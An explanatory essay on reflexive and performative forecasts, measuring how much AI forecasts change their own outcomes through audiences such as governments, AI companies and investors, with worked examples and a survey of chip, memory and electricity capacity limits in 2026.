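# How much AI forecasts change what they predict: a ranking by audience

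## How a published forecast can change its own outcome

A reflexive forecast is one whose publication changes the chance or the size of what it predicts. In the standard example, an agricultural economist predicts a wheat glut and a sharp fall in the price. Growers believe the forecast and put so much land to other uses that the glut never comes, and the price may even rise a little. The philosopher Roger Buck set out the case in 1963, when it was already a stock example, and *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) still builds on it. Other writers call the phenomenon reactivity, performativity or, in Karl Popper's phrase, the Oedipus effect.

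The economist was right about wheat, but the forecast failed because the people who were about to cause the glut read it. People who can change the outcome also read forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). Investors decide which data centres to fund, AI companies choose what to build and how fast, governments write export controls and safety laws, and students pick a profession. Each is an audience, meaning a group that reads a forecast and can act on it. An audience may move the outcome towards the forecast or away from it, and some audiences have much more influence than others.

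### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it moves the outcome away from it, as with the wheat, and self-fulfilling if publishing it moves the outcome towards it. The word "self-fulfilling" goes back to *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), in which the sociologist imagined a sound bank in 1932 that collapses within two days because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and queue to withdraw their money. Merton applied the term only to beliefs that were false at the start. He described the opposite case, which he called a "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote.

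Buck's own definition was stricter. It required that the forecast come true or false because it was published, that people believe it and act on it, and that something about the effect be unexpected. The first condition is the problem, because it requires publication to switch the forecast from false to true or from true to false. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, describes an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones wins only if all ten tosses favor Jones, a chance of less than one in a thousand. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and eighteen people who had not meant to vote turn out for Jones. Now Jones loses only if all ten tosses favor Smith. The odds have reversed, but neither result was ever certain, so a definition like Buck's excludes the case.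 Kopec therefore counts a forecast as reflexive if publication changes the probability of the event, which makes reflexivity a matter of degree.

A forecast can change behaviour a lot without making the exact outcome it predicts much more probable. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) discusses experiments from 1981 in which people could give resources to a common pool. A strict theory of self-interest predicted that they would give nothing. Most groups gave between 40 and 60 per cent, while economics graduate students gave about 20. Researchers dispute whether studying economics had made the students less generous or whether less generous people choose economics. Lowe supposes, for the sake of argument, that hearing the prediction lowered the contributions. The prediction would then have moved behaviour a long way towards zero, while a result of exactly zero stayed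 about as improbable as before. Many AI forecasts also give a quantity or a date, and the size of the shift they cause matters more than whether the number turns out exactly right.

A forecast is reflexive if the outcome would have been different had nobody published it or nobody believed it. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, traces the chain from belief to action to outcome and then asks whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. Merton's bank would have survived if its depositors had trusted it. An insolvent bank would fail whatever its depositors believed, but people in the queue can't tell which kind of bank they are dealing with. Experiments can sometimes isolate the effect of belief. For example, experimenters have told teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, had special promise, and compared those pupils with the rest at the end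 of the year. Nobody can run such an experiment on a national economy, and Harel objects to comparisons with a hypothetical world because no one can verify what would have happened in it. Harel would instead check whether a theory predicted well before people came to believe it and badly afterwards, or the reverse. That works for a wheat model with years of harvests behind it. Most AI forecasts are one-off statements about something new, so we can only compare the outcome with an uncertain estimate of what would have happened if the forecast had not been published.

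Reflexivity also makes a forecaster's record harder to interpret. Kopec points out that if publication alone guarantees an event, the event is no evidence for the theory behind the forecast, because it would have happened whether or not the theory was true. If publication only changes the event's probability, the evidence can become weaker or stronger. Kopec gives the example of an election with three voters, A, B and C, in which an analyst forecasts a win for candidate X on the hypothesis that A supports X. If the analyst doesn't publish the forecast, a win for X is three times as probable when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. If publication persuades B to support X, the ratio drops to two. Other reactions from the voters can raise the ratio to four or lower it to three quarters, in which case a correct forecast counts against the hypothesis.

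### What readers need in order to change an outcome

A forecast can change what it predicts only if people hear it, believe it, have a reason and the means to act on it, and can affect the outcome.

If the economist doesn't publish the forecast of a wheat glut, the growers sow as usual and the glut arrives. The same happens if they read the forecast but don't believe it, because, as Harel notes, a public forecast that everyone disbelieves changes nothing. But a forecast can affect people who don't believe it if they expect others to act on it. A depositor who knows that the bank is sound still has reason to withdraw money if the other depositors seem likely to panic.

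People who hear a forecast may have no reason to act on it. Merton's example is deposit insurance. In the years around the crash of 1929, an average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations. In the twelve years after the federal government began to insure deposits, the average was 28. Congress passed other banking laws in the same period, so insurance does not explain the whole fall. But a depositor with insured savings can believe that the bank is failing and still leave the money there. People may also lack the means to act. Growers who see the forecast a week after sowing have good reason to cut back, but they have no empty fields left to switch to another crop.

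A forecast about animals or machines can change its own outcome, just as one about prices can, if some reader can affect the thing it describes. Merton thought this effect set human affairs apart from nature, since Halley's comet keeps to its orbit whatever astronomers publish. Harel's example of the snow leopard suggests that forecasts can change outcomes in nature too. Some decades ago, many zoologists expected the species to die out soon. Governments and conservation groups reacted, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared that it was no longer endangered. Harel credits the conservation work and counts the forecast as self-defeating, although it came from a natural science.

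Whether readers move the outcome towards the forecast or away from it depends largely on what they gain by doing as others do. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, divides people into "trackers", who copy what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Trackers cause bank runs. Drivers are hermits because they fill a road that a traffic service predicts will be empty. Wheat growers are also hermits, because wheat pays best when their neighbours have planted something else. Sometimes the forecaster also acts on the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, mention video platforms, which prominently display a video when a model predicts that a visitor will like it, making the visitor more likely to watch it.

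### When a forecast comes true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could never yield sound economic forecasts, because any forecast with enough authority would change what it described. A forecaster could try to allow for the reaction, but people would then react to the corrected forecast, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied by distinguishing private predictions, which stay with the forecaster and have no effect, from public ones, which people may act on. They assumed that a correct private prediction is possible and asked whether a correct public one exists too. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about elections, where voters may switch to the predicted winner or support the underdog.

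Their answer is easiest to state with a little notation. Let ŷ be the published forecast and y the outcome that results from it. The response function R connects them:

y = R(ŷ)

A published forecast ŷ comes true when R(ŷ) = ŷ. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that at least one fixed point exists if the quantity stays within a bounded range and R is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast changes the outcome only slightly.

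For a single quantity, there is a short proof that some forecast will equal the outcome it produces. If the outcome is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, it cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. So as the forecast rises gradually from 0 to 1, the outcome starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it. Since the outcome never jumps, the two must be equal somewhere along the way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw this as a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Any unbroken line that crosses the square from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to several quantities at once.

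Suppose that 20 per cent of the wheat crop would go unsold if nobody published a forecast, and that growers cut the actual glut by half a percentage point for each point forecast, so that the resulting glut is R(ŷ) = 20 − ŷ/2. A published forecast of 20 per cent then produces a glut of 10 per cent, while a forecast of 13⅓ per cent comes true. Morgenstern's endless corrections would run 10, 15, 12.5 and so on, converging on 13⅓. The theorem holds even when the corrections do not converge. If growers cut a full point for each point forecast, the corrections would swing between 20 and 0 forever, but a first forecast of 10 would still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) wrote *Reflexive Prediction* to correct Buck, who had read the theorem as a claim about whether the corrections converge.

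The result guarantees only that some forecast would come true if published. The economist who publishes the private estimate of 20 per cent still overstates the glut by a factor of two. To find the right number, the economist would need to know R, including how far the growers will believe what they read, and Palacio-Vera remarks that forecasters may never learn it.

Continuity can also fail. If growers ignore any forecast glut below 10 per cent and all switch crops at 10 per cent or more, low forecasts produce a glut of 20 per cent, high ones produce none, and no forecast comes true. Harel gathers real cases of such jumps from earlier critics, such as shoppers who will pay $39.99 but not $40. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases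 it on a very narrow class of data.

Harel's more serious worry is about inventive readers. Suppose physicists correctly calculate that an asteroid will strike the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it, and the news alarms an engineer into devising one that can. Nobody could have included this reaction in R beforehand. Other readers may want the forecast to fail. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this situation to a game of matching coins in which the forecaster has to show first, and thought it had little practical importance. Harel is less sure that it is unimportant, and suggests that producers under a price cap might hold back supply to discredit the official whose forecasts justify the cap. This is plausible, but Harel concedes that such manipulation would be hard to verify.

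A forecast can also be correct and do damage. Merton's bank has two fixed points, meaning two forecasts that would each come true if published. Depositors leave their money in the bank if a trusted analyst announces that it will survive, and withdraw it if the analyst announces that it will fail. The analyst can't use accuracy to choose between these forecasts, although the depositors would strongly prefer the first. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a related problem with machine learning models that they liken to echo chambers. Such a model can look like the best available on data generated by its own use, even though a different model would have made fewer errors once in use.

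### AI forecasts and their audiences

The theorem does not specify how steeply R rises or falls, which determines how much a given audience changes the outcome. For AI, the size of this effect depends on the kind of forecast, because each kind has its own readers.

Forecasts of hardware supply estimate how many AI chips manufacturers will produce and how much electricity will be available to run them. Chipmakers, power companies and investors consult them before they build. Capability forecasts extend a trend in what AI systems can do, and the companies that train those systems can adopt the trend as a target. Timeline forecasts give the date by which AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as that of a human expert, and are read by company leaders, officials and the public. Adoption forecasts estimate how many businesses will use AI. Their main readers are executives who worry about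 falling behind competitors, and the firms that sell to those executives. Job forecasts cover the work that AI will take over, and they matter to employers, shareholders, workers and students choosing a career. Estimates of how far one country leads another in AI, especially the United States over China, are mainly for governments. People who warn of catastrophe address governments, AI companies and the public, and usually hope that the response will prevent it.

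## Measuring how much each audience moves an outcome

Audience dependence is the slope of the response function R, or how much the outcome changes per unit change in the published forecast. For the wheat growers, R(ŷ) = 20 − ŷ/2, so the slope is −0.5. The slope is positive for self-fulfilling forecasts and negative for self-defeating ones. If it is zero, the published figure doesn't affect the outcome.

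Forecast and outcome have the same units, so the slope has no units. For a timeline forecast, it is how many months the real date moves when the forecast date moves by one month. For a forecast of chip output, it is how many extra chips manufacturers make for each extra chip forecast. A slope of 0.5 means the same in both cases, so we can compare forecasts that otherwise have little in common.

A forecast with a slope of zero for one outcome can still strongly affect another. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hurricane forecast, which can save many lives but doesn't change the storm's path. The slope is zero for the path but negative for the number of deaths, because people who expect a deadly storm leave. Any figure for audience dependence therefore has to specify the outcome.

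The slope can also differ from one part of R to another. For the growers who all switch crops at a forecast of 10 per cent, R is flat except for a large jump at that point. A single figure for the slope is useful only for the range of forecasts that people publish.

### Splitting the slope by audience

Several audiences usually read the same forecast, and to a first approximation their effects add up. The contribution of each audience is a product of four factors:

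contribution = reach × change in belief × change in action × effect on the outcome

Reach is the share of the audience that hears the forecast, weighted by each member's influence. The change in belief is how far these people revise their own estimate when the published figure rises by one point. The change in action is how much they increase or reduce an action for each point they revise their estimate. The last factor is how far each unit of that action moves the outcome. Intermediate units such as dollars or weeks cancel out.

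Because the factors multiply, the whole contribution is small if any one of them is near zero. Chip buyers may all read and believe a forecast of booming demand and place larger orders, but output can't rise this year if the factories are already full. Fybish and Susnjak rate a risk score used in bail hearings as only moderately influential, because a judge makes the decision. They rate credit scores as highly influential, because a bad score can itself cause the default it predicts. They acknowledge that choosing among their three levels (low, medium and high) is subjective.

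Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a similar calculation of how much of the traffic to a price-comparison site Google could influence by ranking the site lower. The calculation assumes that 80 per cent of the site's visits from search engines come through Google, and that 70 per cent of those arrive while the site is in one of the top two positions. Experiments found that consistent demotion could divert up to 66 per cent of the clicks on the top result, and the calculation reduces this by a fifth to allow for the second position. Multiplying the figures gives about 30 per cent. The result is this high only because Google has both a large market share and a strong influence over each visitor.

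### An example with two opposed audiences

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability ŷ of a major AI accident within ten years. When ŷ rises, governments spend more on inspecting AI systems, which lowers the risk. But AI companies take the higher figure as a sign that very powerful systems are close, and they cut testing to build them before their rivals do, which raises the risk. All the numbers in this example are invented.

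| Audience | Reach | Change in belief per point forecast | Change in action per point of belief | Effect on the risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 0.75 | 0.5 points | $2 billion more for inspection | −0.4 points per $1 billion | −0.3 |
| AI companies | 1 | 0.25 points | 2 weeks less testing | +0.4 points per week | +0.2 |

If the risk is 22 per cent when the published figure is zero, the response function is:

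R(ŷ) = 0.22 − 0.3ŷ + 0.2ŷ = 0.22 − 0.1ŷ

Net dependence is the sum of the signed contributions, here −0.1. Gross dependence is the sum of their absolute values, here 0.5. If the forecaster raises the published figure from 10 to 50 per cent, the actual risk falls only from 21 to 17 per cent, because government inspections remove 12 percentage points of risk and the companies' haste adds 8.

The fixed point is a forecast of 20 per cent. It would be about 17 per cent (0.22 ÷ 1.3) if governments were the only readers, and 27.5 per cent (0.22 ÷ 0.8) if AI companies were. The forecast strongly affects what both audiences do, but someone who measured only the net slope would conclude that it hardly matters. The net slope could also easily change sign. If governments became half as responsive, it would go from −0.1 to +0.05, and the forecast would become self-fulfilling instead of self-defeating.

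The figures of 17 and 27.5 per cent assume that an audience that doesn't read the forecast acts as if it had read a forecast of zero. But real governments and companies have their own beliefs about the risk. If both already put it at 20 per cent, publishing that figure would change nothing, and either audience could stop reading without moving the fixed point. The slope would still be −0.1, because it compares one published figure with another. It doesn't show what would have happened if the forecaster had published nothing.

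Adding up the contributions also assumes that the audiences don't affect one another. If a government responds to the forecast by making tests compulsory, companies have less room to cut them, so the companies' contribution depends on what the government does. In such cases the split by audience is only an approximation.

### Related measures

Machine learning researchers have developed measures of their own. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) defined one called ε-sensitivity in the original *Performative Prediction*, the paper on which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's later survey builds. They consider a model with parameters θ and write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results once people have reacted to the model. The response is ε-sensitive if, for any two sets of parameters θ and θ′:

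distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

The distance on the left is the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. So ε is an upper limit on how strongly the population as a whole reacts. Perdomo and colleagues use it to prove that, under certain conditions on the loss function, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if ε is small enough. For a single published probability, the smallest possible ε is the largest absolute slope of R. In the accident example this is 0.1, so ε-sensitivity captures neither the direction of the effect nor the gross dependence of 0.5.

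The same paper has an example with a biased coin in which ε is an ordinary slope. Suppose the chance of heads is 70 per cent plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. A forecast of about 72.2 per cent would equal the resulting chance of heads, but a forecast of 75 per cent gives the smallest average squared error. Although that forecast is slightly higher than the resulting 72.5 per cent chance of heads, it makes the coin more predictable. Exaggerating can therefore reduce a forecaster's average error when readers react to the forecast.

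Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies this incentive with two models of how a forecast p̂ changes an event's original probability p. In the "drift" model, the probability moves part of the way towards the forecast:

new probability = αp̂ + (1 − α)p, with α between 0 and 1

Here α is the slope. It can't be negative, so the model has no room for self-defeating forecasts. The accident example has the same form with p = 0.2 and α = −0.1, which is outside the permitted range. In the "reversion" model, a confident forecast in either direction pulls the probability towards 50 per cent, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home:

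new probability = 0.5w + (1 − w)p, with w = 4(p̂ − 0.5)²

When the original probability is 20 per cent, a forecast of 50 per cent changes nothing, while forecasts of 20 and 80 per cent both raise the probability to about 31 per cent. The slope is −0.72 at a forecast of 20 per cent and +0.72 at 80 per cent, so a slightly higher forecast lowers the resulting probability in the first case and raises it in the second. Chan proves that in both models, unless the original probability is 0, 50 or 100 per cent, the usual methods of paying forecasters for accuracy give them a reason to misreport that probability. Both models assume the public has a single response, so neither can show governments and companies moving the outcome in different directions.

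Performative power comes closer to gross dependence. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) define it as the largest average change that a firm can cause in the behaviour of its users. For each action the firm could take, such as introducing a new ranking algorithm, they measure how far each user's behaviour moves and average these distances. Performative power is the highest of these averages. Because distances have no sign, opposite changes don't cancel out. If half the viewers of a video platform watch one hour more and the other half watch one hour less, the average change is one hour, whereas a signed average would be zero.

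This measure also has gaps when applied to a public forecast with several audiences. It does not show whether people moved towards the forecast or away from it. It covers what each person does, whereas the risk of an accident is a single outcome that everyone shares. A plain average would also count a start-up and a national government equally. And because the measure is based on the most powerful action available to the firm, it gives the firm's maximum possible effect, and a particular forecast may have a much smaller one.

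That feature is useful in practice because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, the measured effect of any one action is a lower bound on performative power. Gross dependence has a similar property. Once researchers know that governments contribute −0.3, the gross figure must be at least 0.3, whatever they later learn about companies. The net figure has no such lower bound, because another audience could offset or outweigh the governments' effect.

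A forecaster can also remove some of the dependence by making the forecast conditional, which means stating the reader response it assumes. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a Covid-19 example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above 50 per cent, and distancing always works. No single forecast can then be correct, as with the growers who all switch crops at 10 per cent. But the forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever officials do. Projections of global temperature under different emissions scenarios are also conditional.

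The condition has to cover every way the forecast affects the outcome. In the accident example, a forecast that assumes a particular government policy removes the governments' −0.3 but leaves the companies' +0.2, so its net dependence on its readers would be twice that of the unconditional forecast. A conditional forecast also can't be tested if its condition isn't met. If officials impose distancing, for example, nobody can check the forecast of many cases without it.

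### Why the slope is hard to estimate

Forecasts and outcomes often have the same causes. Suppose an analyst predicts next year's chip output from this year's orders, and output matches the forecast. The orders alone may have determined output, or half the effect may have come from the orders and half from investors who read the forecast. If the forecast always equals the orders, both explanations fit every year of data equally well. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves this more generally. When a fixed formula turns the facts into a forecast, data on facts, forecasts and outcomes can't separate the forecast's effect from the direct effect of the facts without further assumptions.

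An AI forecast and a company's investment plan could move together because both respond to the same news, such as the release of a surprisingly capable model. A similar problem arises in central banking. When the US Federal Reserve makes a surprise decision on interest rates, private forecasters often revise their forecasts in the opposite direction to the one that standard economic models predict. One explanation was that the decision reveals the Fed's private information. In *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, Bauer and Swanson (2023) argue instead that the Fed and the forecasters are reacting to the same public news. Using regressions that include news that earlier work left out, a survey of forecasters, and market movements around Fed announcements, they find little or no role for the Fed's private information.

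Forecasts can be accurate even when the slope isn't zero, so a good track record doesn't show that they had no influence. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, even when the predictions influence those outcomes. In the accident example, a forecast of 20 per cent comes true even though gross dependence is 0.5.

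Morgenstern also noted that a forecaster with a monopoly affects the outcome more than one with several rivals, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same point about traffic services. If readers in the accident example gave equal weight to two forecasts, each would have half the slope, −0.05 net and 0.25 gross. Withdrawing either one would change little, although the two together have the full effect. Most AI forecasts appear alongside many similar ones, so the effect of a single report differs from the effect of the view it shares with others. Newspapers and other forecasters may also repeat a figure, so it can reach people who never read the original report.

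The most direct way to measure the effect is to vary the forecast and observe the outcome. Random variation breaks the link between the forecast and the facts behind it, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show, but they note that lenders, for instance, can't assign interest rates at random to learn how the rates affect repayment. A public forecaster who published random numbers would soon lose readers' trust, and the effect under study would disappear. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (Du, Xie and Dong, 2026) presents a method that works even when groups react through different and unknown mechanisms, but it requires repeated trials. For a single number, each step involves using the current value, a slightly different one and a proposed improvement in turn, and collecting data on people's reactions to each. That may be feasible for an online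 service, but someone who writes a one-off report on AI can't publish it again with a slightly different predicted date to a public that hasn't seen the first version.

Researchers have very little data on real response functions. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, knew of no study that had measured one in real-world experiments. Such a study would cover only the models tested, and could be very expensive or unethical. The survey also notes that the standard theory doesn't specify how long people take to react. Drivers adjust to a navigation app within hours, while borrowers may need years to learn how a lender's model works. A slope measured after a month can therefore differ from one measured after five years. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), who study such slow reactions in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*,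 say there is no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed rule governs them.

### Three kinds of evidence

For AI forecasts, the evidence comes mainly from randomised information experiments, market reactions and historical tracing. Each covers different parts of the chain from forecast to outcome.

In a randomised information experiment, researchers show a forecast to some participants, chosen at random, and compare their beliefs or choices with those of the others. Because the choice is random, shared causes can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence on the change in belief, and sometimes on the change in action. But because the researchers supply the forecast, they don't learn how many people would have come across it otherwise. Participants may also give the answers they think the experimenter wants, a problem discussed in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*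 (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023). Researchers often recruit from online panels, which can represent workers or voters fairly well but contain few ministers or heads of AI companies. And because an experiment informs only a small share of people, it can't show what happens when everybody reads the forecast and reacts to everyone else.

Market reactions measure the response of investors, who risk their own money. If a share price jumps minutes after a forecast appears, and no other news came out in that interval, then investors probably heard the forecast, believed it and traded on it. The jump therefore measures reach, belief and action together. It misses whatever investors already expected, because the price reflected that before publication. A forecast can also cause a jump by drawing attention to public news that might have moved the price a little later anyway. Unless the forecast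 was about the price itself, its effect on the outcome, such as whether a data centre is finished, still needs separate evidence.

Historical tracing follows a forecast through speeches, memos, laws and budgets to see who read it and what they did next. It is often the only method for an audience such as a single government, which researchers can't randomly split into treatment and control groups. It can also show that a decision led to a new factory or rule. Tracing is weaker at showing what would have happened without the forecast. Officials cite forecasts that support what they already wanted to do, so a citation shows that a forecast reached them but is little evidence that it changed their plans. The evidence is stronger if the plans changed soon after the forecast appeared, if internal documents give the forecast as the reason, and if similar bodies that hadn't seen it kept their plans.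 Even then, tracing usually establishes the direction of an effect better than its size.

None of these methods measures all four factors for every audience, so an estimate of the slope has to combine results from different sources, and their errors multiply. If the estimate of each factor could be anywhere from half to twice the true value, the estimate of an audience's contribution could be anywhere from a sixteenth to sixteen times the true value. This is precise enough to separate a forecast that investors can largely bring about from one that hardly anyone can affect, but not to justify a ranking based on small differences between slopes.

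## Chip output, electricity and construction times

Chip production and electricity supply limit how many AI chips can be installed next year. A forecast of next year's computing power can therefore do little to change the outcome, however many investors and officials read it. A forecast for 2031 could affect the outcome far more, because its readers still have time to build factories and power stations.

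### A ceiling on computing power

Let y be the computing power installed by a given date, and D(ŷ) the amount that buyers want to have installed after reading the forecast ŷ. Let K be capacity, the most that suppliers can deliver and power by that date. The response function is then:

y = R(ŷ) = min(D(ŷ), K)

where "min" means the smaller of the two. If buyers want less than K, they decide the outcome, and the slope of R is the slope of D. If they want more than K, capacity binds. A bolder forecast then lengthens the queue and raises prices, but the outcome stays at K and the slope is zero.

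Capacity, K, stays fixed only until new plants open. The lead time is the delay between a decision to build capacity and its first use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lead time is three years and that 100 units of computing power are installed today. One year ahead, projects already under construction will allow 150 units, and buyers will want 100 + 0.5ŷ, where ŷ is the forecast. Five years ahead, buyers will want 400 + 0.5ŷ. Builders will also have had time to react to the forecast by then, so K will be 300 + 0.5ŷ rather than a constant.

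| Date forecast | Published forecast | Demand | Capacity | Installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one year | 160 | 180 | 150 | 150 |
| In one year | 200 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| In five years | 600 | 700 | 600 | 600 |
| In five years | 1,000 | 900 | 800 | 800 |

Raising the one-year forecast from 160 to 200 changes nothing. Raising the five-year forecast from 600 to 1,000 adds 200 units, a slope of 0.5. The whole increase comes from the builders, because demand exceeds capacity in every row. A two-year forecast would also have a slope of zero, because nothing begun today would open within two years.

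The ceiling on chip supply prevents only increases. If the one-year forecast falls below 100, buyers want fewer than the 150 units available, and the slope below that point is 0.5. A frightening forecast could leave chips unsold within months if it made investors withdraw their money, but an exciting one can't raise output beyond what factories have room to make.

Builders can also respond to a forecast that buyers ignore. Suppose buyers will want 500 units in five years regardless of what anyone publishes. If a forecast of 1,000 leads builders to provide capacity for 800, capacity for 300 units stands idle. The slope is 0.5 for capacity but zero for installed computing power.

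In practice, K is the lowest of several limits, including the supply of chips, the packaging that joins chips to their memory, the memory itself, buildings and electricity. Raising one limit doesn't raise K while another is lower. For example, investors who read a forecast of booming demand and pay for a chip plant won't increase computing power if the data centres are waiting for electrical transformers.

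### Signs that capacity binds in 2026

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has almost no spare factory capacity. S&P Global (2026) put the utilisation of its factories at 96.6 per cent in the second quarter. On the company's July call with analysts (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), the chief executive, C.C. Wei, said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. He welcomed a rival packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more chips. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip, shares production lines with ordinary memory. Wei said he envied memory makers' gross margins of 86 per cent, a level usual only when demand exceeds supply.

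Further up the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent for 2027, which would make about 85, and was looking into another 30 per cent for 2028. Three months later, it concluded that even these increases would not meet demand in either year (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up*, 2026).

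ASML's revisions between July and October follow the pattern in the invented example. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the company's sales forecast for 2026 barely changed, from €43–45 billion to €44–45 billion. ASML now expected a shortage in 2027, but Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) mentions no new machines for that year. The increase ASML is investigating is for 2028. Customers had raised their own forecasts, and some were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. So news of higher demand arrived too late to affect 2026, probably too late for 2027, and in time for 2028.

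The near-term limit on chip output is somewhat flexible. ASML sells upgrades that let machines already installed process more wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut). TSMC converts equipment from its older 5-nanometre process to the 3-nanometre process, which is in short supply, and shifts work between plants. In January, TSMC (2026) expected its revenue to grow by close to 30 per cent in 2026. By October the forecast was about 44 per cent (张, 2026), which implies revenue about 11 per cent higher than the January forecast did. Prices and the mix of products may explain part of the difference, though S&P Global found that higher volume was the main reason the second quarter beat expectations. The January forecast may also have been cautious. Even if the whole revision came from customers reacting to more optimistic AI forecasts, which is unlikely, the effect within the year would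 be about a tenth of output.

### How long new capacity takes

Chip plants are slow to build, and expanding the electricity supply can take longer. Wei, quoted by SemiWiki, says a plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. The International Energy Agency published electricity estimates in two 2025 reports, *Energy and AI* and *Building the Future Transmission Grid*. *Queued Up*, a series from the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tracks how long power plants wait for a grid connection, and its 2024 edition covers projects finished in 2023. The electricity figures are at least a year older than the chip figures.

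| What has to be built | Time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip plant | 2–3 years to build, then 1–2 to reach full output | SemiWiki, quoting Wei |
| New generation of chip technology, from development to full output | 5–7 years | TSMC |
| Data centre | 2–3 years | International Energy Agency |
| Large power transformer | up to 4 years | International Energy Agency |
| Transmission line in a rich country | 4–8 years | International Energy Agency |
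| US power plant, from connection request to operation | nearly 5 years | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory |

A data-centre developer that can't get a grid connection can install gas turbines on site, but there is a queue for those too. At the end of 2025 the American manufacturer GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts of turbines, and it planned to make 20 gigawatts a year from the middle of 2026. At that rate, a new customer would wait about four years, unless the company expanded further or other customers dropped out.

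The times in the table overlap, because a developer can order a transformer while the building goes up, and the slowest item determines when the data centre can open. If the building takes three years and its transmission line takes six, a forecast that persuades investors to pay for both adds no computing capacity for six years. A developer who finds a site with a spare connection avoids the wait, which is one reason such sites are scarce.

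Averages also hide large differences between sites. In October 2026 TSMC announced an additional 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028. That is less than two years after the announcement, although the company may have begun preparing the site earlier. TSMC's second plant in Arizona was structurally complete by January 2026, but the company expects volume production there only in the third quarter of 2027. Moving in and installing equipment takes up most of the time in between. The three years in the invented example is therefore a fair middle figure for a chip plant, but too long for some expansions and clearly too short for a transmission line.

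### Limits that money and law can move

Some limits are physical and would hold no matter who read the forecast. Signals take time to travel between chips, and the steps of a training run must happen in sequence, so beyond some point adding chips no longer makes the run finish sooner. A wafer takes months to process at any price because its many patterned layers are built one on top of another. The industry as a whole can still own more chips despite these limits. The first restricts what developers can do with them in a single run, and the second delays each batch without restricting how many batches different plants process at once.

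Most of the limit on installed computing power comes from the industry's past decisions. ASML makes about 65 standard EUV machines a year because it and its suppliers built factories for that many. TSMC used to have a policy of not adding capacity for a generation of chips once it had reached the planned level, but it has now broken that policy for 3-nanometre chips because of demand for AI, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). A forecast of lasting demand was enough to change the policy, which had been part of the limit on computing power.

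Permits and public rules set other limits. In January, TSMC was still applying for permission to start its fourth Arizona plant, and Wei said the company had to meet the requirements even though government had helped it. Grid connections depend on studies by the network operator, and transmission lines need consent along the whole route. A government that believed a forecast of rapid AI progress could shorten these procedures or, if the forecast alarmed it, lengthen them or limit what others may buy, as US export controls do for Chinese companies.

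Money and law therefore affect K much more than physics does, but they act slowly. An extra $10 billion for chip plants today can't raise output next spring, and a new permitting law shortens the wait only for projects that still need permits. The industry's limits are about as firm as physical ones for a one-year forecast, but hardly any of them are fixed over ten years.

### Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030

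The best-known attempt to work out these ceilings is *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, published by the research group Epoch AI in August 2024. The computing power used to train the largest AI models had been growing about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phones had spread at their peak (twofold a year) or solar power capacity had grown between 2001 and 2010 (1.5-fold a year). The study examined whether this growth was technically feasible until 2030, given four constraints: electricity, chip manufacturing, training data, and the "latency wall", its name for the delays in a training run described above.

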